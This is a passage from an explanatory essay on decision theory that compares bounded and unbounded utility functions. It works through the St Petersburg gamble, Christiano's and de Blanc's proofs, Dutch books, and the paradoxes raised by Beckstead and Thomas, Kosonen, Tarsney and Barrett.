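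The seventh, P7, extends the theory to all other acts. If you like one act at least as much as every consequence another act might have, you must like it at least as much as the other act. For example, if you would rather go to Cardiff than on any of the holidays in a raffle, you should prefer Cardiff to a ticket. The axiom also applies in reverse, so if every holiday in the raffle is at least as good as Cardiff, the ticket is too. Savage thought of P7 as a stronger version of his sure-thing principle, under which you should prefer an option now if you would prefer it whatever you learned.

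Savage did not realise at first that his axioms imply a bound. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn published a proof in 1970. To see the idea, suppose that utility is unbounded, and compare the St Petersburg gamble with a "Petrograd" gamble, which uses the same coin but makes every prize one unit better.

1. Both gambles are better than any single prize. However good the prize, a version of either gamble that stops after enough flips already has a higher expected utility.
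2. The St Petersburg gamble is therefore better than every prize you could win in the Petrograd gamble. By P7, it is at least as good as the Petrograd gamble.
3. By the same reasoning, the Petrograd gamble is at least as good as the St Petersburg gamble, so you must be indifferent between them.
4. Yet the Petrograd gamble pays more however the coin lands. Even if only its first prize were better, Savage's earlier axioms would require you to prefer it.

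The contradiction disappears if utility is bounded, because neither gamble can then be better than every possible prize.

*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) attributes the bound to P7 combined with two other features of Savage's framework. You can divide the states of the world into infinitely many cases, each with some weight in your decisions, and you must have preferences between all possible acts, including ones that nobody could offer you. Someone who wants to keep unbounded utility can reject that last requirement. They can also drop P7 and keep a utility function for finite gambles. A bookmaker who offered only finite gambles could not then exploit them, but expected utility might not describe their preferences in other cases.

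### Christiano's proof

These theorems are about people who can rank every pair of gambles and whose rankings are transitive. In 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, posted a proof on LessWrong that assumes neither of these things. It doesn't assume that the person has a utility function or that anything has a numerical value. It shows that nobody's preferences can meet three conditions:

- Antisymmetry: you never prefer A to B while also preferring B to A.
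- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. That is, you would give up any of them for a 50% chance of the next, with some fixed starting point, such as no prize, as the alternative.
- Dominance: take two lists of gambles, and suppose you prefer the first gamble on list B to the first on list A, the second on B to the second on A, and so on. Then you would rather have a gamble picked at random from B than one picked from A with the same probabilities.

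For finite lists, dominance is closely related to the independence axiom. Christiano also applies dominance to infinite lists. Mathematicians call a random pick from such a list a countable mixture.

Suppose the prizes are 1, 3, 9, 27, and so on, counted in happy days, and that you value them as Bostrom's Pascal does. You prefer a coin flip for 3 days to 1 day for certain, since the flip gives you 1.5 days on average. Let G be a gamble with the results in the middle column of this table, which continues forever. Now suppose we replace each result with the coin flip in the right column.

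| Probability | Result in G | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nothing | a coin flip for 1 day |
| 1/4 | 1 day | a coin flip for 3 days |
| 1/8 | 3 days | a coin flip for 9 days |
| 1/16 | 9 days | a coin flip for 27 days |

You prefer every replacement to the result beside it, so by dominance you prefer the new gamble to G. In the new gamble, half of the first row gives you 1 day, a chance of 1/4; half of the second gives 3 days, a chance of 1/8; half of the third gives 9 days, a chance of 1/16; and so on. The other half of every row gives you nothing, a chance of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. These are exactly the chances in G, so you prefer G to itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

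The factor of two isn't essential. Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism assumed that you would always accept 0.999999 times your current chance of a prize if the prize grew enough. Christiano's construction also works if each prize in G is 0.999999 times as likely as the one before it. Fanatics who accept Wilkinson's premise must therefore reject dominance for infinite lists, while people with bounded utility can accept dominance because they reject the premise.

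The proof applies to people who avoided Mennen's calculation by having no utility function. If you feel there is always something more than twice as good, your preferences contain a conflict even if they are incomplete and sometimes circular. But you don't have to resolve that conflict by accepting a bound. People who stand by the Allais choices on reflection have already rejected independence, and they may not find dominance any more compelling.

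Christiano's stronger version assumes that outcomes can get both better and worse without limit. It needs only a weaker form of dominance, under which a random pick from a list of gambles is worse than the status quo if every gamble on the list is worse, and likewise for better. He divides a single gamble in two ways, once into gambles that are all worse than the status quo and once into gambles that are all better.

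One reader gave little weight to contradictions that depend on the St Petersburg gamble, because every theory has trouble with it. The sure-thing principle seems to imply that the gamble is better than itself, since it is better than any result you could learn it had. The reader concluded that principles developed for finite cases need adjusting, and that the sure-thing principle should not apply to gambles that are better than all their outcomes. Christiano replied that this change would be too drastic. If you can mix gambles that are all better than some outcome and get something that isn't even as good as that outcome, he would no longer describe you as maximising expected utility.

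### Losing for certain

Yudkowsky dismissed Vann McGee's argument because he would not give up unbounded utility to save a decision theory. The argument is a Dutch book, a set of bets that you would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. We can build a similar one with the St Petersburg coin, measuring the stakes in units of utility and assuming that gains and losses from separate bets add up.

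| Bet | You lose | You win | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first heads is on flip 1 | 3 if it is on flip 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 4 if it is on flip 2 | 9 if it is on flip 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 10 if it is on flip 3 | 21 if it is on flip 4 | 1/16 |

The bets continue in the same way, and each has a positive expected gain, so you accept them all. If the coin lands heads on the first flip, you lose 1. If the first heads is on the second flip, you win 3 and lose 4, and if it is on the third, you win 9 and lose 10. You always lose exactly 1 unit. (The chance that the coin never lands heads is zero.)

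A bounded utility function would protect you from this series, because the stakes more than double from one bet to the next. But the bookmaker also needs you to accept infinitely many bets. If you stop after three, you might win 21 units and aren't certain to lose anything. A person with unbounded utility could reasonably take any finite number of these bets but refuse the infinite package.

Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs describe an exploitation that takes only two offers, though it starts with a gamble that has infinitely many outcomes. You own a St Petersburg gamble with prizes in utility, and a genie who knows the result offers to tell you for free. Whatever you learn, the prize is finite. The genie then offers to swap it for a new St Petersburg gamble if you pay $100, and you accept because the new gamble has infinite expected utility. So if you listen, you are certain to end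 up with a gamble just like your original one, but $100 poorer. Foreseeing this, you would pay the genie $50 not to tell you the result.

You could avoid both losses by deciding at the start to listen and then refuse the exchange. *Unbounded utility functions and precommitment* defends this solution by pointing out that people have other reasons to commit themselves to rules they will later want to break. It admits that such commitments are messy and risky, and that a bounded utility function is cleaner. The commitment also requires you to turn down something you think is infinitely better than what you hold.

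### Beliefs that make every option diverge

You might hope to ignore all this on the grounds that nobody will ever offer you a St Petersburg gamble. Under Solomonoff induction, though, you are already facing one. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* shows why for someone who values happy lives in proportion to their number. Consider a computer program that reproduces everything you have observed so far and then simulates a long happy life m↑↑↑m times. The program needs some huge but fixed number of bits, C, plus about log₂ m bits to specify m, so its probability is about 2^(−C)/m. Multiplying by the number of lives gives

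2^(−C) × (m↑↑↑m)/m,

which soon becomes enormous as m increases. The sum over all values of m is infinite. Hypotheses like these remain possible whatever you do, so you can't escape the problem by avoiding muggers.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (Peter de Blanc, 2007) proves a much more general result. Suppose you give some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits your observations, meaning every such hypothesis whose predictions a program can work out. Suppose also that each hypothesis's probability is at least some positive lower limit that a program can calculate from the hypothesis's place in a list of programs. Finally, suppose a program can calculate your utility function. Then your expected utilities converge if and only if that function is bounded. If it is unbounded, the expected utility of every option is undefined, so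 expected utility theory can't recommend anything.

The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs on a certain input, ignoring programs that never finish. B(n) exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. De Blanc turns the programs that produce these outputs into hypotheses under which you gain or lose at least that much utility. The probabilities of these hypotheses have a computable lower bound, so they can't shrink fast enough to compensate. Infinitely many of the hypotheses therefore contribute a term of absolute value at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum doesn't converge.

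*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes, and lists several ways to avoid the problem. One is to use a utility function that no program can calculate. For example, if utility were the length of the shortest program that produces your observations, it would be unbounded but have a finite expectation. However, that utility function doesn't match what people who value life without limit care about. Another option is to rule out some computable hypotheses. De Blanc thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest solution.

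A leverage penalty could also prevent the divergence if it lowered the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to the utility at stake. The resulting probabilities would have no computable lower limit, so de Blanc's theorem would not apply. One LessWrong reader suggested such a penalty but doubted that it would be useful. The penalty would also make your beliefs depend on what you value, which is hard to justify.

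### Keeping to well-behaved gambles

Scott Garrabrant, who isn't a fan of unbounded utility himself, thought that Christiano was blaming the wrong thing. In his view, most of the problems come from combining a utility function with probabilities that give it no finite expectation. Unbounded utility is basically fine if extremely good and bad outcomes are also sufficiently unlikely. Suppose that heads on the nth flip wins you a prize with a utility of n, rather than 2ⁿ. The prizes still have no upper limit, but the expected utility is

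½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2.

If you mix finitely many gambles that each have a finite expected utility, the mixture also has a finite expected utility. The expectation also stays finite when you learn that an event has happened, provided you had given it a probability above zero. So a person could have orderly preferences over all such gambles and never encounter G. They would have to exclude some infinite mixtures, because the St Petersburg gamble is an infinite mixture of sure prizes that each have a finite utility.

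Nate Soares also objected to the infinite mixtures. He did not accept that combining infinitely many reasonable states of belief must give another reasonable one. He argued that you could consider a St Petersburg gamble in a thought experiment and still think that very long runs of it are less likely in reality than their short descriptions suggest. He offered no theory of why, and called the idea a wild guess.

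Others have rebuilt Savage's theory along similar lines. Peter Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics"* (1993) keeps most of the axioms without the bound. The post *Utility need not be bounded* starts with finite gambles and adds infinite ones only as limits of these. The post compares this to the theory of integration, which starts with simple functions, extends the definition as far as possible, and accepts that some functions have no integral rather than concluding that the real numbers must be bounded.

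This approach excludes the Pasadena gamble, in which you flip a coin until it lands heads, on flip n, and win 2ⁿ/n units of utility if n is odd or lose that amount if n is even. Its expected utility is 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which can have any sum if you rearrange the terms. The approach still allows the St Petersburg and Petrograd gambles, and under the theory they are equally good because both have infinite utility. The author accepts this and says we shouldn't trust our intuition that Petrograd is better. A reader objected that people do give some probability to being offered a Pasadena gamble and can say whether they would take it, so a theory that excludes it leaves out some of their beliefs and preferences. The author answered that no theory with reasonable-sounding axioms can accommodate every preference people might express.

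Jeffrey's own decision theory, which he based on mathematics by Ethan Bolker, also permits unbounded utility. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, a person has preferences about how the world might turn out, and nobody can construct new gambles at will. If the world as the person conceives it contains no St Petersburg gamble, the theory doesn't require them to have a preference about one.

Christiano agreed that his proof assumes preferences over all probability distributions, and that it is reasonable to reject that assumption. But he replied that our actual uncertainty about the future may already be of the St Petersburg kind, at least if we care about the expected number of happy people. He had become unhappy with unbounded utility when he tried to estimate the value of things like faster technological progress. With utility proportional to population, he could find no sensible way to get a coherent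 answer.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord 2025) gives an example of how easily an expected value can be infinite. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction every year, and you consider every rate up to 1% equally likely. There is a 1/2 chance that the rate is between 0.5% and 1%, in which case humanity will last about 139 more years on average. There is a 1/4 chance that it is between 0.25% and 0.5%, which gives about 277 years, and so on. Each range adds about 69 years to humanity's expected future, and there are infinitely many ranges, so the total is infinite. To get a finite answer, you would have to consider rates close to zero much less likely. There may be good reasons to do so, but wanting a finite answer isn't evidence about the risk of extinction.

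Soares said this point shifted his view a little. He still found that probabilities and utilities worked well for everyday reasoning, when he had divided the world into a small number of possibilities.

Another restriction would allow each decision only finitely many possible outcomes, even if there is no limit to the number of decisions a person might face. Christiano doubted that we can separate decisions in this way. Your parents' choices about how to raise you affect what you would do in every situation you might encounter. If there are infinitely many of those situations, your parents' choices had infinitely many possible outcomes.

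### Adding infinite numbers

Ord wants to keep unbounded utility and still compare gambles like these. He objects that a bound changes how we rank even finite options, merely to solve a technical problem about infinity. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small numbers as well as the ordinary ones. Each hyperreal corresponds to an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω, and 2, 4, 6, … represents 2ω. To add up an infinite series, Ord takes the sequence of its running totals. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, …, so its sum is ω.

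To evaluate a gamble, Ord goes through the possible utilities in order (1, 2, 3, 4, …), multiplies each by its probability, and keeps a running total. In the St Petersburg gamble, only the utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on have a nonzero probability, so the total grows slowly: 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …. This sequence has the value log₂ ω, rounded down, which is infinite but far smaller than ω. A 50% chance of playing is worth exactly half as much, whereas in the usual arithmetic both would have the same infinite value.

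The result depends on the order of addition. If you added one term for each coin flip instead, the gamble would be worth 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω. Ord notes the discrepancy and uses the order of utilities. He also lists several unsolved problems. For example, he has no principled reason to measure infinite values by ω rather than another infinite number, and some sums depend on arbitrary choices in how the hyperreals are constructed.

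The drawback is that infinite values violate the continuity axiom here, just as they do in Pascal's wager. If an eternity in heaven is worth ω, any chance of it that isn't infinitely small is better than the St Petersburg gamble. Ord thinks it reasonable either to give up the axiom or to allow infinitely small probabilities, since some of these options seem infinitely better than others.

People who give up continuity can still describe their preferences with numbers of some kind. *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) proves that any complete preferences have a utility function with values in some extension of the real numbers, if they meet a coherence standard similar to one the statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed for bets.

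Christiano's proof still holds if we allow larger numbers, however, because the only numbers it uses are probabilities. You can improve every part of G and end up with G again, but if a theory gives G a single value, G can't be better than itself. Ord's method must therefore violate dominance for infinite mixtures if it allows unbounded utility. It also doesn't help Bostrom's Pascal, whose choice involves only finite amounts, so under it he should still hand over his wallet.

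### What the proofs leave open

The proofs show that unbounded utility is incompatible with certain sets of conditions. No theorem settles whether to give up unbounded utility or one of the other conditions, so we have to choose which axioms to accept.

Much depends on whether principles such as dominance are as compelling for infinite lists of possibilities as for finite ones. Russell and Isaacs argue that they are, since the usual reasons for the finite version don't depend on how many possibilities there are. If you would prefer B to A whatever happened, it seems irrelevant whether there are ten possibilities or infinitely many. But many rules of ordinary arithmetic fail for infinite sums. You can add ten numbers in any order and get the same total, whereas the order can change the sum of an infinite series, as it does in the Pasadena gamble.

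To have preferences over every conceivable gamble and keep dominance, you have to accept a bound on utility. You can consistently have unbounded utility if you leave some gambles out or let dominance fail for them. The mugger's offer is then still a problem for you, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to it without any extension. The theorems about infinite gambles don't show that someone who pays him is inconsistent.

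## What a bounded utility function commits its owner to

A bounded utility function lets people avoid the contradictions that infinite gambles cause, but it commits them to some strange choices in finite cases. Several of these choices involve ordinary probabilities and no mugger.

### The devil's offers

You are dying and hold a ticket for one more happy year of life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and each seems worth accepting. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below one in 10^21, so you will almost certainly die that night.

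Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use this story to pose a three-way dilemma. Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* had described a similar series of offers more than a decade earlier. Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of these features:

- Fanaticism, which they call recklessness.
- Timidity: sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a tiny reduction in the probability of getting it.
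- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The reasoning is the same as in Wilkinson's chain of gambles: without timidity, transitivity leads to fanaticism.

People who maximise a bounded utility function have transitive preferences and are not fanatical, so they must be timid. Suppose the utility of n more years is u(n) = n/(n + 100), and you start with a sure ten years instead of one.

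| Trade | Years | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 0.090909 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.9990 | 0.499500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.9980 | 0.907274 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.9970 | 0.987132 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 0.9960 | 0.995011 |
| 5 | 1 million | 0.9950 | 0.994910 |

You accept the first four trades and refuse the fifth, passing up 900,000 extra years to avoid a 0.1% risk. You would still refuse if the devil offered a googolplex years instead of a million, because the fifth ticket would be worth no more than 0.995010.

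Beckstead and Thomas use an example in which you probably won't get the prize anyway to answer the objection that a 0.1% risk is serious when you already have 100,000 years to lose. Their version is about saving lives, but it works for years too. You have a 10% chance of winning 100,000 years in a raffle. Someone offers to multiply the prize by ten, but in one winning case out of a hundred you will get a consolation prize of 99,000 years instead. Each further round multiplies the main prize by ten again and takes another 1,000 years off the consolation prize.

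After 100 rounds you would have a 9.9% chance of 10^105 years and otherwise nothing. With the function above, this has an expected utility of 0.0990, compared with 0.0999 for the original raffle ticket, so you must refuse one of the rounds. You refuse the fifth, which would raise the main prize from one billion years to ten billion. You do so to keep 1,000 years of a consolation prize that you have a one in 1,000 chance of getting.

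Bounded utility can produce odd choices even in a gamble on a fair coin. In an example adapted from Beckstead and Thomas, option A gives you 10^12 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Option B gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If a second of misery is as bad for you as a second of happiness is good, the same function makes you choose A, because its curve is so flat by 10^12 happy years that the extra years add less utility than the extra second of misery removes. Mennen's refusal to gamble a civilisation for one a hundred times larger looks sensible, but under a bounded function it results from the same flattening.

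A lower limit on utility is harder to defend than an upper one. The counterpart of refusing the fifth trade is choosing a 99.5% chance of a million years of misery over a 99.6% chance of 100,000 years. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional bad years become less bad as they accumulate. Yet a utility function without a lower limit offers no defence against Yudkowsky's mugger.

### Lives in ancient Egypt

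Now suppose that utility is u(N) = N/(N + 10^10), where N is the number of happy lives there have ever been. You can either add 10 billion happy lives for certain or take a 50% chance of adding 40 billion. The table gives the expected utility of each option.

| Happy lives in the past | 10 billion more for certain | 50% chance of 40 billion more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0.600 | 0.576 |
| 15 billion | 0.714 | 0.723 |

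The certainty is better if there were 5 billion happy lives in the past, and the gamble is better if there were 15 billion. They are equally good at exactly 10 billion. So if the rest of history contained 9.9 billion happy lives, your decision would depend on whether ancient Egypt contained 50 million or 150 million. Nothing you do can affect the ancient Egyptians, and it seems absurd to consult an Egyptologist before choosing. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit raised the same objection to average utilitarianism in the early 1980s.

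*In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives a more extreme case. You are almost certain that the world contains 10^10 people, but there is a one in 10^18 chance that you are the only one. You can either add 10^60 lives if the other people exist or add a single life if you are alone. If the utility of 10^10 lives is already close enough to the upper bound, a bounded utility function commits you to the second option, which Barrett calls "worse than fanatical".

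The function in the table does not lead to that choice, because 10^10 lives take it only halfway to its limit. But if the big world contains 10^30 lives, adding 10^60 more raises your utility by only about 10^(−20). A one in 10^18 chance of adding 10 billion lives to an almost empty world raises your expected utility by about 50 times as much.

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report an equally happy past but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation forged the records to hide its misery. With bounded utility, the inhabitants might prefer helping a few people in the unlikely event of a forgery to helping everyone alive if the records are genuine, because in that case the world is already so good that further improvements add hardly any utility.

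One reply is that we are never certain about the past, and this uncertainty makes someone with bounded utility choose almost as if their utility were linear when the stakes are modest. Suppose you think the number of happy lives in history could lie anywhere in an enormous range, with no sharp jumps in probability. For a given total T, adding one life for certain raises the probability that history reaches T by some tiny amount s. A 50% chance of adding four lives raises it by about ½ × 4s = 2s. If this holds for every T, the gamble gives you a better chance of reaching every total. So if you think more happy lives are better, you should take the gamble, whether or not your utility is bounded.

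Philosophers say that such a gamble stochastically dominates the alternative. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a general result that the option with the higher expected value becomes dominant with enough background uncertainty. This happens less readily when the option is a tiny chance of something vast. A one in 10 quadrillion chance of anything can raise the probability of reaching T by at most one in 10 quadrillion, and saving one life for certain may raise it by more. So you can treat ordinary charity almost linearly and still refuse a mugger. But the reply doesn't help with a choice between 10 billion lives and a chance of 40 billion if your uncertainty about the past covers only a few billion.

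A different curve removes the influence of the past when the past is fixed. With u(N) = 1 − e^(−N/k), each additional life adds a fixed fraction of the utility that the previous one added. A larger past therefore shrinks what every option adds by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Apart from the straight line, only exponential curves have this property. However, this curve has no lower limit. If enough miserable lives can make the total negative, utility falls faster and faster as they are added, so the curve limits how much utility a mugger can promise but not how much he can threaten to take away.

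*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that people with unbounded utility sometimes can't ignore distant events either. Let W be a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2, 4, 8, … happy lives. Let X and Y each create 1, 3, 7, … lives with the same probabilities. W is clearly better than either one. Suppose X happens here and Y in a distant galaxy, and a separate coin links their results. The columns show how that coin lands and how many flips the St Petersburg coin takes.

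| | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, here | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y, far away | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W in both places | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

If distant events never mattered, replacing X with W here would be an improvement whatever happened far away, and so would replacing Y with W there. Having W in both places would then be better than having X and Y, but the totals are the same in every column.

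A fanatic can reply by limiting the principle that distant events are irrelevant to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Linear utility satisfies this weaker principle, but bounded utility of the total doesn't. Russell asks what could justify the weaker principle without also justifying the full one, and leaves the question open. Linear utility keeps an advantage in finite choices, but the restriction makes it harder to argue that distant events couldn't possibly matter.

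Russell also describes a way to keep utility bounded while ignoring distant events completely. You assign one bounded utility function to nearby events and another to distant events, then add the two. The ancient Egyptians then add only a constant, which doesn't affect your choice. However, once a distant galaxy nears its own limit, no number of extra happy lives there can make up for a large loss here. The number of separate regions must also be limited, or their limits must shrink. Otherwise a mugger could promise to fill one galaxy after another with happy lives.

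### Better for no one and worse for Alice

Kosonen proves that anyone who adds up everyone's well-being and then applies a bound to the total must sometimes choose a gamble that is worse for some people and better for nobody. This violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that a gamble is better overall if it is better for some people and at least as good for everyone else.

Suppose a total well-being of W has a utility of W/(W + 100), and Alice evaluates gambles over her own well-being with the same curve. She can have 100 for certain or take a coin flip between 400 and 50. The flip has an expected utility of 0.57, compared with 0.50 for the certain 100, so it is better for her. If she were the only person in the world, the flip would also be better overall.

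Kosonen then adds other people whom Alice's choice can't affect. Their lives depend on the same coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 10,000 | 0 |
| Alice, if she plays safe | 100 | 100 |
| Alice, if she takes the flip | 400 | 50 |

On heads, Alice's extra 300 is added to an enormous total and raises overall utility by only 0.0003. On tails, her loss of 50 lowers it by 0.17. If overall utility is a bounded function of the total, it is therefore better overall for her to play safe, even though the flip is better for her and makes no difference to anyone else.

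Changing Alice's attitude to risk doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose a coin flip would either raise or lower her well-being by a fixed amount. If you never thought the flip worse overall than leaving her alone, however well off everyone else was, each additional amount of well-being would have to matter at least as much as the one before, so utility would have no upper limit. If you never thought the flip better than leaving her alone, utility would have no lower limit, by the reverse argument. With both limits, you must favour the flip in some circumstances and oppose it in others, depending only on how other people are doing. Whether the flip is good for Alice doesn't depend on them, so you will sometimes act against her interests when this benefits nobody.

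The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if ex ante Pareto holds, and individual and overall good both satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If every person counts equally and there is no limit to how many people might exist, that sum is unbounded.

Defenders of a bound can reply that other theories also violate ex ante Pareto. Some versions of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, violate it. Kosonen finds that ignoring small probabilities violates it too, and that average utilitarianism and many other theories do so if individual utilities are unbounded. But total utilitarians often use ex ante Pareto to argue against prioritarians, and they can't easily do that if they adopt a bound.

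### Small changes to likely outcomes

A bound also protects less against fanatical choices than it appears to. Tarsney compares two choices that differ only in what would happen anyway. The first is between saving one person and taking a one in 10 billion chance of saving 20 billion people. These numbers are chosen to suit the curve N/(N + 10^10), where N is now the number of people who survive a disaster.

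| | Almost certain | One in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Save one person | 1 | 1 |
| Take the gamble | 0 | 20 billion |

In the other choice, 20 billion people already have almost a 50% chance of surviving. You can save one extra person for certain or raise the 20 billion's chance by one in 10 billion.

| | Just under 50% | Just over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Save one extra person | 20 billion + 1 | 1 |
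| Raise the chance | 0 | 20 billion |

In both tables, the second option saves one more life on average than the first. Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds choosing the second option fanatical in one table should find it equally fanatical in the other. But someone with this bounded function chooses differently in the two tables. In the first, the sure life is worth 10^(−10) and the gamble 0.67 × 10^(−10), so they save the one person. In the second, the extra person is about equally likely to survive alone or alongside 20 billion others, and in the latter case the extra life adds only a ninth as much utility. Its expected value therefore falls to 0.56 × 10^(−10), less than the gamble's, so they let the one person die to improve the odds for the 20 billion.

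If the good outcome has a 50% chance, the effect is modest, because the value of saving one life for certain falls by less than half. The effect is much larger when the good outcome is already likely. If a future with 10^15 happy lives were 99.9999% certain, this person would let someone die to raise its probability by little more than one in 10^16, because the life they could save would almost certainly be part of a world so good that one more life would add almost no utility.

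Tarsney argues that nearly all practical choices resemble the one in the second table. A vote, for instance, slightly raises a candidate's existing chance of winning, and almost never gives a chance to a candidate who had none. Efforts to prevent human extinction are similar, since survival is neither impossible without your help nor certain with it.

Tarsney proves that no theory can refuse in both tables unless it gives up something very basic. Suppose there is some sure improvement, such as one more life, that you always prefer to any shift of at most p in probability, whatever outcomes it shifts between. To keep the example short, let p be one third and start with four lives in each of three equally likely states.

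| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds one life in every state and, in return, moves a one-third probability from a good outcome to a much worse one. By your rule, every trade is an improvement. Yet you end up with three lives for certain instead of four, which is worse, so your preferences go in a circle. The circle would still exist if p were one in a trillion, but it would take a trillion trades.

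To escape this problem, you would have to accept circular preferences, deny that every outcome can be improved, or deny that you should prefer a certain better outcome to a certain worse one. Some people with bounded utility might choose the last option by letting their utility function reach its maximum, for example at any world at least as good as a trillion long and happy lives. Further improvements would then not affect their choices. Tarsney finds this implausible and would rather allow incomplete preferences. Everyone with non-circular preferences faces the problem, so it isn't a special objection to bounded utility, but it does show that having bounded utility doesn't always justify ignoring small probabilities.

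### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett rejects fanaticism but doesn't think a bound is the right alternative. In his view, each additional happy life has to count morally as much as the last, because anything else would be arbitrary. You could accept this and still bound the utility you use in decisions, but he thinks the results would be wrong even when probabilities are high. In one of his cases, you can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research that has a 90% chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. If the world is already close enough to the limit, maximizing expected bounded utility means saving the 1,000.

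Barrett is more attracted to ignoring tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. On this view, you compare what would happen if you acted with what would happen if you didn't. You can therefore save the one person in both of Tarsney's tables, and the ancient Egyptians don't affect your choice, because they are the same whether or not you act.

Barrett answers the devil by saying that the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but a single grain isn't a heap. Similarly, no single trade seems to make your chance of success negligible, but after enough trades it clearly is. People with bounded utility can use part of this answer, since nobody knows exactly where their own utility curve flattens out. But it suits them less well, because on Barrett's view you start refusing trades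 when your chance of success is tiny, whereas the person with the utility function n/(n + 100) stops while it is still 99.6%.

Tarsney's theorem implies that a view which always refuses must produce cyclic preferences, and Barrett describes such a case. Suppose, unrealistically, that you ignore probabilities of up to 5%. You have $1,000,000 for certain, and someone offers you $50 to take a 5% chance of losing the million. You ignore the risk and accept. You then judge the next offer against what you now have, so you accept the same offer again. Twenty such trades would leave you with $1,000 and no chance of the million. Barrett replies that fanatics are open to similar exploitation through St Petersburg gambles. Someone who maximises a bounded utility function avoids both kinds of exploitation.

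### A bound on your own life and a bound on the moral total

Anyone whose utility function has an upper limit must refuse one of the devil's bargains, whatever the function measures. The examples of the ancient Egyptians and Alice are a problem only for people whose utility function adds up the value of everyone's lives and bounds the total.

For someone whose utility depends on the length of their own life, the fixed background is the years they have already lived. It is much less strange for someone who has enjoyed 10,000 happy years to care less about the next hundred than someone who has enjoyed twenty does. Barrett's charge of moral arbitrariness doesn't apply either, because morality doesn't require you to want each extra year of your own life as much as the last. Bostrom's Pascal could therefore accept a bound on the value of his own happy days without much difficulty. But as Kosonen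 notes, the mugger also promises to help many orphans, and a bound on the value of helping them would need a different defence.

Yudkowsky's victim has a harder problem, because the mugger threatens only other people. Suppose 10^30 happy lives will exist unless the mugger carries out a threat to prevent them all, and that $5 given to charity would save a thousandth of a life. Someone whose utility is linear in the number of happy lives, N, should pay the mugger $5 if the probability that paying stops the mugger is above 10^(−33). Someone with the bounded utility function N/(N + 10^10) should pay if that probability is above 10^(−53), so in this case the bound makes them far easier to mug. If the threat were carried out, their utility would fall from almost its maximum to zero, while saving a thousandth of a life in a world with so many happy lives would add almost nothing.

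They could instead bound the value of the difference their own choice makes, so that the 10^30 lives don't reduce the value of their $5. But they would then judge each choice from a new starting point, as Barrett's traders do. Suppose they value a gain of N lives at N/(N + 10^10) and a loss of N lives at minus that amount, and extend Tarsney's example to a trillion equally likely states. Each trade saves one more life in every state but one, and loses a trillion lives in that one, which is a different state for each trade. They accept every trade, because the nearly certain gain of one life outweighs the one in a trillion chance of losing a trillion lives by a factor of about 100. After a trillion trades, they have one life fewer in every state than at the start.

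## Whether inconsistent preferences should be made consistent

The commenter who told Mennen that people have no utility functions expected sensible people to end up with a bounded utility function if they made their preferences more consistent. But bounded utility can require you to learn about ancient Egypt before deciding how many lives to create. People might reasonably keep their inconsistent preferences unless the inconsistency leads to something worse.

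### A money pump and some ways out of it

The usual argument for consistency is that inconsistent people can lose money for nothing. Suppose you hold a ticket to Amsterdam. You prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and you would pay $1 to make any of these swaps. A trader makes you three offers:

1. You pay $1 and swap Amsterdam for Bangkok.
2. You pay $1 and swap Bangkok for Cardiff.
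3. You pay $1 and swap Cardiff for Amsterdam.

You now hold the ticket you started with and have $3 less. A hundred rounds would cost you $300.

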